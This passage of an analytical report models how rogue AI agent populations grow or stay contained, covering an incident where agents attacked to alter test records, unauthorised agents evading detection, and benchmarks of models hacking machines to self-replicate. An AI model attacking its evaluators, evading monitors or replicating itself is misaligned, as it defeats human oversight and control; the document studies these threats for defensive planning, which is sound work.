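Agents in these models become infected without deciding whether to join. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models that decision for the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which 684 of about 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. In a mean field game, many interchangeable players each respond to the population as a whole rather than to particular others.

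The agents were taking a hacking test and could already forge the right answers, but they believed that the scorer might check how they had obtained them. In the model, an attack offers a chance to alter that record. Each agent chooses whether to attack and when, before its running time ends, and it cannot take the decision back. At a given moment, conditions favour attacking if

π(ψ + εaB) > (1 − π)η.

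Here π is the probability that agents assign to such a check, and ψ is the rate at which an attacker can fix its own record. B is the share of the population on the board, a sets how quickly attackers find a fix that works for everyone, and ε is the weight an attacker puts on that shared benefit. Agents perceive a shutdown risk of η.

An equilibrium is a pattern of attacks over time that arises when every agent makes its best response to that same pattern. Graber looked for multiple equilibria by starting from two guesses, one in which nobody attacks and one in which everybody on the board does. From each guess, a computer worked out the agents' best responses, used the resulting pattern as the next guess, and repeated this until the pattern stopped changing. The model would be bistable if the two starting guesses led to different patterns. Both guesses led to the same pattern at all 4,236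 parameter combinations when nobody removed attackers, and at all but five when attackers could be removed.

The two branches coincide because attackers discourage each other. When more agents attack, they find a general fix sooner, and agents that waited can then use it without having taken any risk. Attacking therefore becomes less attractive as agents expect more attacks, which corrects starting guesses that are too low or too high. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes. Graber contrasts this with earlier games about botnets and corruption, in which contagion or imitation reinforces participation and can produce several equilibria.

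Participation can still change sharply when beliefs change. In one set of runs, with an artificial population and a simpler decision rule, the share that attacked rose from zero when π was 20% to 37% when π was 26% and 88% when π was 31%. The last two figures come from calculations that had not fully converged. Each belief still led to a single level of participation.

A search of this kind does not prove that only one equilibrium exists. A small bistable region could lie between the tested combinations, and an equilibrium might be unreachable from either starting guess. Graber also reports full convergence at only 3,454 of the 4,236 points. Mutual discouragement alone does not guarantee a single equilibrium either. If two groups of agents could each do the risky work, the first group might attack while the second waits in one equilibrium, with the roles reversed in another. Graber describes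 uniqueness as an open question.

The result also depends on what attackers can change. When Graber let attacks produce a new capability that everyone could use for further attacks, the two starting guesses led to different patterns at 9.1% of the points. Early attacks then made later ones more worthwhile, an effect missing from the original model. But this version fitted the incident barely better than the original, and the two-outcome solutions that had seemed to fit well disappeared when Graber reran the calculation with finer time steps.

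The original model fits poorly too. It roughly matches the number of attackers and the hour of the main surge, but an S-shaped curve with three parameters fits the cumulative number of attackers better than the game does with five. The fit improved greatly once Graber allowed agents to hold different beliefs and added the times of the discoveries that agents had posted during the incident. The model could then fit well even if agents influenced each other only through those discoveries. The absence of bistability in the original game is therefore weak evidence about the real agents.

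### Lineages that die out while numbers rise

A rogue population can grow without limit even if every group of rogue agents eventually dies out. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) describes a growing authorised population that occasionally produces unauthorised agents. Ecologists call this a source–sink process, because one population keeps supplying another that would otherwise die out.

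Let A be the number of authorised agents and U the number of unauthorised ones. From one generation to the next,

A(t+1) = aA(t) and U(t+1) = bU(t) + cA(t).

The authorised population grows because a is above one. Each unauthorised agent leaves b unauthorised successors on average, and b is below one, so every unauthorised lineage eventually dies out. But each authorised agent also produces c new unauthorised agents. The solution is

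U(t) = U(0)bᵗ + cA(0)(aᵗ − bᵗ)/(a − b).

The term with U(0) fades away, and the rest eventually grows at the same rate as the authorised population. Take a = 1.1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.001, with 1,000 authorised agents and no unauthorised ones at the start:

| Generation | Authorised agents | Unauthorised agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 20 | 6,727 | 11 |
| 50 | 117,391 | 196 |
| 100 | 13.8 million | about 23,000 |

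If defenders removed all 196 unauthorised agents in generation 50, there would be about 507 in generation 60, almost exactly as many as if they had done nothing. A sudden leak of 1,000 extra agents would also make little difference, because only about one of those agents or their descendants would remain after ten generations. The model has no critical size because b stays the same whether there are ten agents or ten thousand.

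In the long run, the outcome depends on the production of new arrivals. If the authorised population stopped growing at 117,391, the unauthorised one would level off at about 235. Each new arrival adds an average of 1/(1 − b) agent-generations to the cumulative total, or two in this example. Cadotte shows that this total stays finite only if the number of arrivals, added up over all generations, is finite. If arrivals fall in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the unauthorised population tends to zero, but the cumulative total still grows without limit.

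Cadotte notes that alternating between two sets of controls can also make a population grow, even if either set alone would eliminate it. Suppose one set lets each agent of type X leave two agents of type Y but stops type Y from reproducing, and the other set does the reverse. Under either set alone, the population dies out within two generations. If defenders switch sets every generation, a population that starts with the type that can reproduce under the first set doubles each generation, again regardless of its size.

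Source–sink growth can also push a population past a tipping point that another mechanism creates. In the earlier example of collaborating agents, the low equilibrium disappeared when the inflow exceeded about 4.9 units a week. If one in a thousand authorised agents produced a rogue agent each week, 4,900 authorised agents would reach that limit, provided the rogue agents could find each other and work together.

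### A workforce that fails gradually

In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, modelled a less visible kind of spread among AI systems that help to build later AI systems. Some of the work these systems do is uncooperative, meaning that it makes future systems harder to oversee and more likely to do uncooperative work themselves. This work can take place inside authorised systems, so an uncooperative share of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of agents have escaped.

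The share, q, moves towards the fraction of new AI labour that is uncooperative. Once human labour has become negligible, and if both kinds of work reproduce equally well, the equation is

dq/ds = 1.75(F_u/F − q), with F_u = (1 − O)[k(1 − q) + q].

Time s advances by one unit each time AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7. F is all new production, and F_u is the uncooperative part. Leakage, k, is the fraction of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative systems, and O is the fraction of uncooperative behaviour that developers have found and fixed.

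With EleutherAI's central estimates, the share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. It passes 10% when AI systems do about ten times as much of the work as humans, and 20% only after AI labour has grown to thousands of times human labour. The share does not change suddenly when AI labour overtakes human labour. Changing the starting share or the human contribution alters the early path but not the long-run one. Failure can still be fast. At the assumed growth rate, the quickest quarter of the simulated runs that ended above 20% passed that level within about five months of AI labour matching human labour.

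The model contains a feedback loop that might have created a tipping point. Uncooperative systems develop ways to evade detection, which lowers O and helps them spread. At the central estimates, this effect is too weak to create one, partly because monitoring gets harder as AI systems become more complex, whether or not they try to evade it.

With other values, the same equations can have two outcomes. Suppose evasion is as productive as monitoring, monitors detect half of all uncooperative behaviour when it is rare, and the rates of fixing and discarding bad work stay at EleutherAI's estimates. If leakage is 10%, the uncooperative share has stable equilibria at about 46% and 100%, and an unstable one at about 84%, which is the tipping point. This tipping point has little practical meaning, because EleutherAI considers its model unreliable when the uncooperative share is large. One reason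 it gives is that cooperative systems might run out of capacity to suppress the others. That limit, which the model omits, could create a tipping point at a much lower share.

Smooth failure also depends on the parameters staying constant. If leakage jumped suddenly, for example because a new generation of models was much harder to align, failure would be abrupt. The change in leakage would explain the speed of the failure, so that speed would not be evidence that the uncooperative share had passed a critical level. EleutherAI expects detected misbehaviour to rise visibly after such a jump, because the new systems would need time to develop better ways of hiding.

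### How an observer could tell the difference

Every model in this section is consistent with rapid growth. Each is also consistent with some outbreaks dying out while others take off, because small outbreaks can die out by chance even when they grow on average. In models with a tipping point, by contrast, outbreaks below the critical size shrink on average.

The most direct test for a threshold is to compare growth per unit in groups of different sizes under the same conditions. Among the collaborating agents, larger groups lost a smaller percentage of their members per interval. Independent agents would lose the same percentage at every size, and in an SIS infection larger groups would have lower growth per unit. Losses that shrink with size would be a warning, but only groups that grew would confirm a threshold, since the benefit of size might level off before losses turned into growth.

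The observer would also have to know where new agents came from, for example from records of which agent created which. In the source–sink example, the total eventually grows by 10% per generation while the agents already outside halve in number. An observer who counted only the total would conclude that the agents were reproducing successfully, and one who followed only a few lineages would conclude that they were under control.

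Large disturbances give different results in different models:

| Model | If defenders remove most of the units | If a leak suddenly adds many units |
|---|---|---|
| SIS infection above its threshold | Numbers return to the same level | Numbers fall back to the same level |
| Source–sink growth | Numbers return to the rising trend | Numbers fall back to the rising trend |
| Low equilibrium and critical size | Numbers fall to the low equilibrium if they are now below the critical size | Numbers run away if they are now above the critical size |

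In the AgentWorm projection for Kimi-K2.5 with 50% cleanup, an outbreak cut from about 14,800 agents to 100 would regrow to half its former size in only about 12 cycles. Small disturbances are less informative, because slow recovery from them can signal an approaching fold, but an SIS infection also recovers slowly when its reproduction number is close to one.

Passive monitoring may not be enough. In EleutherAI's simulations, every run that ended well had a counterpart that ended badly, and the two runs' rates of observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of each other indefinitely.

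A sudden surge is especially hard to interpret because many agents may be responding to the same news. In the Hugging Face incident, Graber found that attacks by new participants came in bursts after major discoveries, and that each burst faded within two to four hours. This suggests a response to outside events more than a chain reaction, although a chain reaction would also fade as fewer agents remained to join. Agents that were already attacking made these discoveries, at a rate of roughly one per thousand agent-hours of attack, so a larger attack may have brought the next discovery sooner. Separating the two explanations would require comparing agents that learned of the same discovery when different numbers of others were attacking.

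## Which capability threshold separates containment from runaway

For agents that act alone, one level of capability separates decline from growth at every population size. A tipping point replaces this single threshold with three. Below the growth floor, no population can run away, however large. The low equilibrium vanishes at the fold, so above the fold even a population that starts at zero eventually runs away. Above the single-unit threshold, one unit multiplies on average without any inflow.

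A model is bistable when capability lies between the growth floor and the fold. In that range, the outcome also depends on whether the rogue AI exceeds a critical size, which falls as capability rises.

### The thresholds when defenders have a fixed capacity

In the capacity-limited model, the net growth rate g can measure capability. The example has S = 100, H = 500 and an inflow of four units a week. Defenders can never remove more than 100 units a week, so a large enough population outgrows them at any g above zero, which makes the growth floor g = 0.

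Both outcomes are possible as long as √S > √(gH) + √σ. Solving for g gives the fold:

g = (√S − √σ)²/H = (10 − 2)²/500 = 0.128.

A lone unit faces a removal rate of about S/H, or 20% a week, so the single-unit threshold is g = 0.20.

| g | Low equilibrium | Critical size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 19 | None | Always contained |
| 0.04 | 27 | 1,873 | Depends on starting size |
| 0.08 | 38 | 662 | Depends on starting size |
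| 0.12 | 74 | 226 | Depends on starting size |
| 0.15 | None | None | Always runs away |

As g rises from 0.04 to 0.12, the contained population grows by only about 47 units, but the sudden leak needed to tip it into runaway growth shrinks from about 1,850 units to about 150. A team that tracked only the number of rogue agents would miss most of the decline in the safety margin.

The row for g = 0.15 lies between the fold and the single-unit threshold. A lone unit and its descendants shrink by about 5% a week on average, so a laboratory that tested one unit at a time would conclude that defenders could contain these agents. But four new arrivals a week are enough to keep the population growing. Growth is slow, at only 2.2 units a week when the population is about 77, and the population takes about 92 weeks to go from zero to 500.

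These two thresholds differ only because of inflow. Without it, the critical size falls to zero as g approaches 0.20, and the contained state disappears at the same level where a lone unit starts to multiply.

Limited capacity creates the gap between the growth floor and the single-unit threshold. If defenders removed 20% of units a week at every size, all three thresholds would be at g = 0.20. *Backward bifurcation underlies rich dynamics in simple disease models* (2015) reports a similar result for limited medical treatment: without the term that levels off, only one equilibrium with the disease remains.

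Virus researchers also name the two ends of a bistable range separately. In an example from *Backward bifurcation and saddle-node bifurcation in virus-immune dynamics* (2021), the "post-treatment control threshold" is a value of about 2.91 for one model parameter, and the "elite control threshold" is about 3.33. Between these values, the same patient could end up in either of two stable states.

### Collaboration and increasing returns

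The other two models measure capability differently. For the collaborating-agents model, the table below measures it by p(1), the success rate of a lone agent, and keeps the collaboration gain β at 0.035. For the increasing-returns model, it uses a, the monthly return on a stock of $1,000. The remaining values come from the earlier examples.

| | Limited defenders | Collaborating agents | Increasing returns |
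|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of capability | g | p(1) | a |
| Growth floor | 0 | None | 0 |
| Fold | 0.128 with four new units a week | About 1.5% with four new units a week | About 0.012 with $1,000 a month from outside |
| Single-unit threshold | 0.20 | 20% | 0.10 for a unit with $1,000 |
| Critical size without inflow | S/g − H | [(1 − p(1))/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β) | (δ/a)^(1/φ) |

In the collaboration model, growth is possible at any lone success rate p(1), provided that κ exceeds μ and β is above zero. The formula implies that a group of more than about 587 agents would grow even if a lone agent never succeeded. The critical size falls as agents improve. Without inflow, it is about 136 at a lone success rate of 5%, 29 at 10% and 6 at 15%. Crawley and Tanaka plot this decline and recommend that laboratories re-estimate the critical size for each new generation of models.

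The fold is far below the single-unit threshold in this model. With four arrivals a week, containment fails once a lone agent succeeds about 1.5% of the time, although it would have to succeed 20% of the time to multiply by itself. This assumes that new arrivals can find and join the group.

Under increasing returns, the single-unit threshold depends on how much the unit owns. A unit with $1,000 needs a = 0.10, ten times the value in the earlier example, while one with $10,000 needs only about 0.032. Without outside money there is no fold, because the return on a tiny stock is close to zero however large a is, so a population that is poor enough always shrinks.

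Limits on large populations can raise the minimum capability needed for growth. If a bottleneck caps the work that collaborating agents can do, as in Crawley and Tanaka's second variant, no population grows unless groups of 16 succeed more than about 6.2% of the time. In the increasing-returns example where friction eventually outgrows the gains, *a* must exceed about 0.0063 for any population to grow.

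In models with a high equilibrium, inflow can also lower the minimum capability needed for bistability. *Size-structured populations* (2009) gives an example in which a population without inflow can at best replace its losses, and only at one size. A small inflow splits that size into two equilibria and makes the model bistable. Stopping the inflow would then remove the high stable equilibrium, which it cannot do in the capacity-limited model.

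### From a growth rate to a success rate

A value such as g = 0.128 means little until it is expressed as something agents do. Suppose each unit makes r attempts a week, each attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ units, and friction removes a fraction f of units a week. Then

g = rκq − f.

With one attempt a week, one new unit per success and 10% weekly friction, the growth floor is a success rate of 10%, the fold is at 22.8% and the single-unit threshold is 30%. The bistable range, which runs from the growth floor to the fold, is less than 13 percentage points wide. Within that range, raising the success rate from 18% to 22% cuts the critical size from 662 to 226.

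Whether a success rate is safe or dangerous depends just as much on the other quantities. The fold would be at 45.6% if an attempt took two weeks, at 11.4% if each success added two units, and at 17.8% if friction were 5% a week.

### Why a benchmark score is not this number

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues came closer to measuring q than most benchmarks do. They told agents to break into a named computer and install a working language model on it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse.

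The 81% figure is well above the fold of 22.8%, but it does not prove that containment has already failed, because each target had one easy vulnerability, no defensive software and a graphics processor powerful enough to run the model. Outside the laboratory, an agent would first have to find such machines, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck.

Time pushes the estimate the other way. A replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent could make many attempts a week. Suppose an agent tries one randomly chosen machine an hour, or 168 a week, succeeds 81% of the time on machines like those in the test, and always fails on the rest. Suppose also that each new agent is as good as the first, and that friction is 10% a week:

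| Share of machines that resemble the test targets | New units per unit per week | g | Outcome with S = 100, H = 500, σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.36 | 1.26 | Always runs away |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.04 | Depends on starting size |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | −0.09 | Always contained |

The same test score is therefore compatible with all three outcomes, and the answer depends on a share that the test didn't measure.

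A score may also count successes that don't produce a fully capable replicator. Air and colleagues counted a run as successful if the installed model responded, whether or not it could replicate further. Claude couldn't copy its own weights, so it installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a weaker public model. When copies of Qwen attacked further targets, their success rates were 9% and 6%. The 81% success rate would therefore apply only to the first generation, and later growth would depend on the lower rates.

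The gap was wider still in tests that Anthropic published in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, a very large public model, directed the spread across eight emulated Android devices and reached all of them in four of five trials. The devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on them. No other public model in the tests could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2, so a device that ran only the small model wouldn't count as a new unit. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic had also removed some security steps.

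Many evaluations score parts of the process instead. RepliBench, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests the component tasks of replication. The institute treats failure on these tasks as evidence that a model can't replicate, but not success on all of them as a guarantee that it can. An agent that passes each of eight steps 80% of the time would complete all eight in only 17% of attempts, if the failures were independent.

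Success rates on UK AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute still judged models unlikely to self-replicate in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to obtain new computing resources and keep access to them.

Counting refusals as failures can be enough to move a score across the fold. In Air and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse, but in only 15% of all runs. With one attempt a week and the other values above, a 33% success rate would make runaway certain, while 15% would leave room for containment. The 15% figure is more relevant if rogue agents would refuse as often as the tested ones, and the 33% figure if something had already made them willing to do the task.

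Finally, a success rate doesn't account for lost replicas. Palisade Research, which ran the replication test, built a simulator that chains the measured successes together and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Claude Opus produced 13,000 replicas in 12 hours in this simulation, which the researchers call an upper limit. That is a doubling about every 53 minutes. Because the simulation leaves out losses, it can't locate a threshold.

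### What moves the thresholds

Defenders can change S, H, the inflow or friction. The next table compares changes to the original example. The critical size in the table is for agents with an 18% success rate, which gives g = 0.08 at 10% friction.

| Change | Fold in g | Fold as a success rate | Critical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.128 | 22.8% | 662 |
| Twice as many analysts (S = 200) | 0.295 | 39.5% | 1,937 |
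| Each analyst finds units twice as fast (H = 250) | 0.256 | 35.6% | 937 |
| Each removal takes half as long (S = 200, H = 1,000) | 0.147 | 24.7% | 1,415 |
| Inflow cut from 4 to 1 a week | 0.162 | 26.2% | 729 |
| Friction raised from 10% to 20% a week | 0.128 | 32.8% | None: always contained |

Rewriting the fold helps to explain the differences:

g = (S/H)(1 − √(σ/S))².

S/H is the removal rate that a lone unit faces, and the squared term, 0.64 in the original example, is the fraction of that rate left after accounting for inflow. Doubling S and halving H both double S/H, but doubling S also makes the inflow smaller relative to capacity, which raises the squared term to 0.74. Cutting the inflow raises that term to 0.81 and leaves S/H unchanged. Even stopping all leaks couldn't raise the fold above S/H, which is 0.20.

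The ceiling on removals, S, matters more against large populations. Without inflow, the critical size is S/g − H, so doubling S adds 1,250 units in the example, while halving H adds only 250. An inflow of four units adds little to a population of 662, which gains about 53 units a week from its own work.

Faster removal therefore raises the critical size a lot but the fold only slightly, because analysts facing a small population spend most of their time searching. The critical size would matter more to a company that fears a sudden leak of a thousand agents, and the fold would matter more to one that expects a steady trickle of increasingly capable agents.

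The ranking also depends on the starting values. If the inflow were 25 units a week instead of four, the fold would be at 0.05. Halving H would raise it to 0.10, but cutting the inflow to a quarter of its value would raise it to about 0.113. Preventing leaks would then do more than better searching, the reverse of the result in the table.

Doubling S always does more than halving H in this model, because it has the same effect as halving both H and the inflow if the population is counted in pairs of units. But the two changes may not cost the same. If the money that would halve H could pay for only 20% more analysts, hiring them would raise the fold to 0.160 and the critical size to about 923. Halving H would raise them to 0.256 and 937, so improving the search would be the better purchase by both measures.

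Unlike the other changes, friction lowers g itself and leaves the fold in g where it was. For agents with an 18% success rate, 20% weekly friction makes g negative, so the runaway branch disappears. Increasing S or cutting H or σ cannot remove that branch, because none of these changes moves the growth floor. But for agents with a 35% success rate, the same friction leaves g at 0.15, above the fold, while doubling the number of analysts would still preserve a contained state.

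Ecologists see the same effect when losses take a constant share of a population. In *Factors affecting establishment and population growth of the invasive weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia*, a model of common ragweed has the critical density

θ/{(1 − P)[(1 − P)λ − 1]},

where λ is the number of offspring per plant, P is the share of plants that die before they fruit, and θ is the strength of the Allee effect. With λ = 5, the critical density is 1.3θ when half the plants die and 6.7θ when 70% do. At 80% it becomes infinite, and no population can grow.

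A higher critical size can also reverse growth that has already started. A rogue population of 800 with g = 0.08 would run away under the original defences. Twice as many analysts, faster searching or faster removal would each raise the critical size above 800, so the population would begin to shrink. Cutting the inflow to one a week would not raise the critical size above 800. *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?* describes a similar hope in pest control, that a population below its threshold could go extinct without further intervention.

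Stronger suppression can widen the bistable range, though. Doubling S extends it from 0.128 to 0.295, so agents with g = 0.20, which were certain to run away, can be contained if their numbers are kept low. That margin might not last long. In Air and colleagues' test, the success rate rose from 16% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 81% with Opus 4.6, about three months later. If q rose that steeply in the outside world, a single new generation of models could cross the whole bistable range, even with twice as many analysts.

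## Crossing the threshold and getting back

In the capacity-limited example (S = 100, H = 500 and an inflow of four units a week), a net growth rate of g = 0.08 gives a low equilibrium of 38 units and a critical size of 662. A contained population can still start growing out of control if many agents arrive at once, if the agents slowly improve, if the population happens to grow by chance, or if defenders respond too late to a change. Getting back below the critical size is harder than staying below it, because a team that can hold the population at 38 units indefinitely can't shrink a population of 1,000.

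### A sudden release

If a leak raises the population to 600, the population initially shrinks by about 2.5 units a week, whereas at 700 it initially grows by about 1.7.

| Week | Starts at 600 | Starts at 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 700 |
| 10 | 569 | 721 |
| 26 | 490 | 784 |
| 52 | 273 | 1,102 |

After ten weeks, one population has shrunk by only 5% and the other has grown by only 3%. By the time anyone could tell them apart with a rough count, the second population is harder to stop.

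The largest possible release depends on how many agents someone is already running together. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about fluid flow, while its published data on teams of agents in cybersecurity tasks stop at 16. The tasks differ, but a deployment of 10,000 that went rogue together would start far above 662.

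One proposal is "population pacing", in which laboratories increase the number of agents step by step in controlled environments and measure how their success changes with their number. Pacing would also limit the size of a release. But when the critical population size comes from the defenders' limits, tests of the agents alone can't locate it.

### A slow rise in capability

A population can also cross without any release. If g rises from 0.08 by 0.0005 a week, it passes the fold at 0.128 in week 96. By then the low equilibrium has risen to 125 units, but the population lags behind it. In numerical integration, the population is about 69 units in week 96 and 92 in week 120, and it doesn't pass 500 until about week 173.

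Ashwin and colleagues note that a slow passage through a bifurcation can delay tipping in this way. The delay gives defenders time to act if they know the system has passed the fold. Doubling their capacity in week 120 would restore a contained state, with a critical size of about 884. But defenders would see little reason to do so from the number of rogue agents, which has risen by only about 54 in more than two years.

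### Luck in small groups

The chance that a small group dies out despite positive average growth follows from a short calculation. Let each unit add another at rate b and disappear at rate d, independently of the rest. The next event in a lone unit's life is a gain with probability b/(b + d) and a loss with probability d/(b + d). After a gain there are two units, and both lines have to die out. The probability p that the whole line dies out therefore satisfies

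p = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)]p².

The solutions are 1 and d/b. If b is greater than d, the probability is d/b. Otherwise, extinction is certain. Because founders are independent, a group of n dies out with probability

(d/b)ⁿ.

Biologists use the same result for dividing cells. In *Cell Population Growth Kinetics in the Presence of Stochastic Heterogeneity*, a typical fast-growing cell divides with probability 0.5 and dies with probability 0.01 in each step, so its line has a 2% chance of dying out. For epidemics, *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* gives the chance that one case starts a major outbreak as 1 − 1/R₀, which is the same formula with R₀ = b/d.

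In the capacity-limited example, a very small population loses about 20% of its units a week to defenders, and 10% friction brings d to 0.30. If agents make one attempt a week, succeed 35% of the time and add one unit per success, b is 0.35. A population with one founder then has an 86% chance of dying out, compared with 21% for ten founders and 1% for thirty. If agents succeed only 18% of the time (g = 0.08), b is below d and the formula predicts that every small group dies out. The formula applies only while the population is small, because removal per unit falls as numbers grow.

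### How chance blurs the critical size

Brian Dennis, an ecologist and statistician, warned in 1989 that conservationists should consider both chance and Allee effects when they estimate how large a population must be to survive. Dennis (2002), in *Allee effects in stochastic populations*, showed that when growth is partly random, a population's chance of taking off rises with its starting size along an S-shaped curve. The curve is steepest at the critical size, which no longer sharply divides certain decline from certain growth.

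The reason is short enough to give in full. Let P(N) be the probability that a population of N reaches some large size before it falls back to a small one. Let m(N) be its average growth per week, and v(N) the variance of its weekly change. For a population that changes in many small random steps, P satisfies

½v(N)P″ + m(N)P′ = 0, so P″ = −[2m(N)/v(N)]P′.

P increases with starting size, so P′ is positive. The curve therefore bends upwards where average growth, m(N), is negative and downwards where it is positive. The bend changes direction at the critical size, where m(N) = 0. The amount of randomness, v(N), affects how steep the curve is but not where the bend changes direction.

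Solving the equation numerically for agents with an 18% success rate and 10% friction gives these chances of runaway growth:

| Starting size | Chance of takeoff |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1% |
| 550 | 1.5% |
| 600 | 12% |
| 650 | 40% |
| 700 | 75% |
| 750 | 94% |
| 800 | 99% |

In the release example, the population of 600 has about a one in eight chance of runaway growth, and the population of 700 has a one in four chance of shrinking back.

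The range of uncertain outcomes is this narrow because units gain and lose members separately, so most of the random variation averages out. If successes were ten times rarer but each added ten units, average growth would be the same, but a population of 500 would take off about 8% of the time. Events that affect every unit together would widen the range further. For animals, these include storms, floods and fires, and *Pushed beyond the brink* (2014) describes how such fluctuations can drive a population below its critical density. For rogue agents, the equivalent might be a newly discovered vulnerability that all of them can use, or a patch that closes one.

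An S-shaped curve is also evidence that a critical size exists. Dennis found no turning point in models with random births and deaths but no Allee effect. For example, the chance of takeoff with independent founders is 1 − (d/b)ⁿ, so each extra founder adds less than the one before. *Allee effects and resilience in stochastic populations* (Dennis, Assas and colleagues, 2015) reports that biologists have applied Dennis's statistical test for the turning point to invasive species. Researchers could use the test on rogue agents only if they could compare many small releases in a controlled setting.

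Chance could in principle also carry a population from its low equilibrium past the critical size. At g = 0.08, with independent gains and losses, the average wait is more than 10³⁰ weeks, so this will practically never happen. At g = 0.12, it takes roughly 165 years on average to get from the low equilibrium to 500 units, and at g = 0.127 it takes roughly ten years. Chance of this kind therefore matters mainly near the fold, where it makes the crossing happen sooner.

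Large fluctuations matter much further from the fold. Dennis and colleagues simulated a population with a strong Allee effect, steady immigration and an upper limit on its size. When fluctuations were strong, the population kept switching between its low and high states. They argue that distance to the threshold is an incomplete measure of safety, because the time a system spends on one side also depends on the strength of random forces. A rogue population without an upper limit would be less likely to switch back, since it moves further from the threshold as it grows.

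### Many small escapes

For independent agents, the chance that at least one starts a lasting line rises with the number that escape, and is the same whether they escape together or one at a time. With b = 0.35 and d = 0.30, that chance is 79% for ten agents. A laboratory that counted each lone escape as a minor incident would underestimate the total risk.

When there is a critical size, the outcome depends on how units are grouped and when they escape. At g = 0.08, a single release of 700 units would probably run away, whereas seven releases of 100 would each shrink back if they came years apart. If 100 extra units escape every 20 weeks, on top of the regular inflow of four a week, the population settles into a cycle between about 68 and 168 units. If they escape every ten weeks, the population runs away, because the extra escapes add an average of ten units a week, while the net loss between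 escapes never exceeds 9.5 units a week at any population size.

Biologists have studied the same problem in invasive species. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, a meta-analysis, found that the number of individuals introduced was the strongest and most consistent predictor of whether a species became established. It recommends reducing introductions to single figures or zero. Evidence is mixed on whether one large introduction is worse than several small ones. *Parsing propagule pressure* found that the number of introductions mattered, not their size. Sinclair and Arnott, in *Strength in size not numbers*, found the reverse in sexually reproducing populations.

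The second result fits populations in which small groups struggle to find mates. Rogue agents that need each other's help would face a similar problem, so a single large release would be more dangerous than frequent small leaks. The small leaks could be just as dangerous if agents can succeed alone.

### A defence that arrives late

Suppose a new model doubles g from 0.08 to 0.16 overnight. The new value is above the fold, so the low equilibrium vanishes and the population starts to grow from 38. Doubling S to 200 would bring back a contained state, with a low equilibrium of 18 and a critical size of about 707. The population will fall to that equilibrium only if it is still below the critical size when the extra capacity arrives.

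Integrating the growth equation from 38 to 707 with the old capacity gives 64.8 weeks. The table also shows the capacity that would just stop growth at each stage:

| Weeks after the jump | Population | Removal capacity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 119 | 120 |
| 52 | 311 | 140 |
| 60 | 494 | 167 |
| 65 | 720 | 202 |
| 70 | 1,146 | 269 |

A year after the jump, 40% more capacity would still be enough, but eighteen weeks later defenders would need almost three times their original capacity. Waiting for better evidence might be reasonable in the first year, while the population grows slowly, but the same wait in the second year greatly increases the capacity they need. If hiring and training analysts takes six months, defenders have to decide to hire within about 39 weeks of the jump, when there are fewer than 200 rogue agents.

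### Conditions that change too fast

The late defence fails because the low equilibrium temporarily disappears, so this is tipping at a bifurcation. Ashwin and colleagues use "rate-induced tipping" for a different case, in which a stable state exists throughout but moves too fast for the system to follow.

Under a simple rule for a state that moves at a steady speed, the system trails behind the state by a distance equal to that speed divided by the rate at which the system recovers from small disturbances. The system tips if this lag exceeds the distance to the edge of the safe region. In one model of the global climate, a certain shift in conditions is harmless when the constant that sets its speed is 0.18 a year, but causes tipping at 0.19.

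A rise in g alone can't cause rate-induced tipping in the capacity-limited model. If only g changes, the low equilibrium below the fold is always under 125 units and the critical size is always above 125, so a contained population never ends up above the critical size. A combination of changes can cause tipping. Suppose a leak has raised inflow to 13 units a week and, at g = 0.08, the population has settled at 223. A company then cuts the inflow to one a week, and later a new model raises g to 0.15. The low equilibrium is now 25 and the critical size is 135, so the population tips if it is still above 135 when g rises.

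The population stays contained if the new model comes more than about eight weeks after the leak closes, because by then the population has shrunk below 135. If the model comes sooner, the population runs away, even though a contained state existed at every stage. A company could avoid this by delaying the new model until the population from the old leak has shrunk below that level.

### The cost of getting back

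Reversing the change that caused a runaway usually isn't enough to end it. Ecologists call this hysteresis. *Critical Transitions in Nature and Society* (Scheffer, 2009) illustrates it with lakes, where turbidity and vegetation follow a different path when nutrients fall than when they rise.

In the rogue AI model, growth stops at size N only if removals match gains. The capacity this takes is

S = (σ + gN)(H + N)/N.

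The next table shows two ways to stop growth. One is to expand the team while g stays at 0.08. The other is to keep the original capacity of 100 and reduce g, for example by raising friction:

| Population | Capacity needed at g = 0.08 | g needed at a capacity of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 126 | 0.063 |
| 2,000 | 205 | 0.038 |
| 5,000 | 444 | 0.017 |

A capacity of 100 could have contained a small population at any g below 0.128. Once the population has reached 5,000, the same capacity can contain it only if g falls to less than a seventh of that value.

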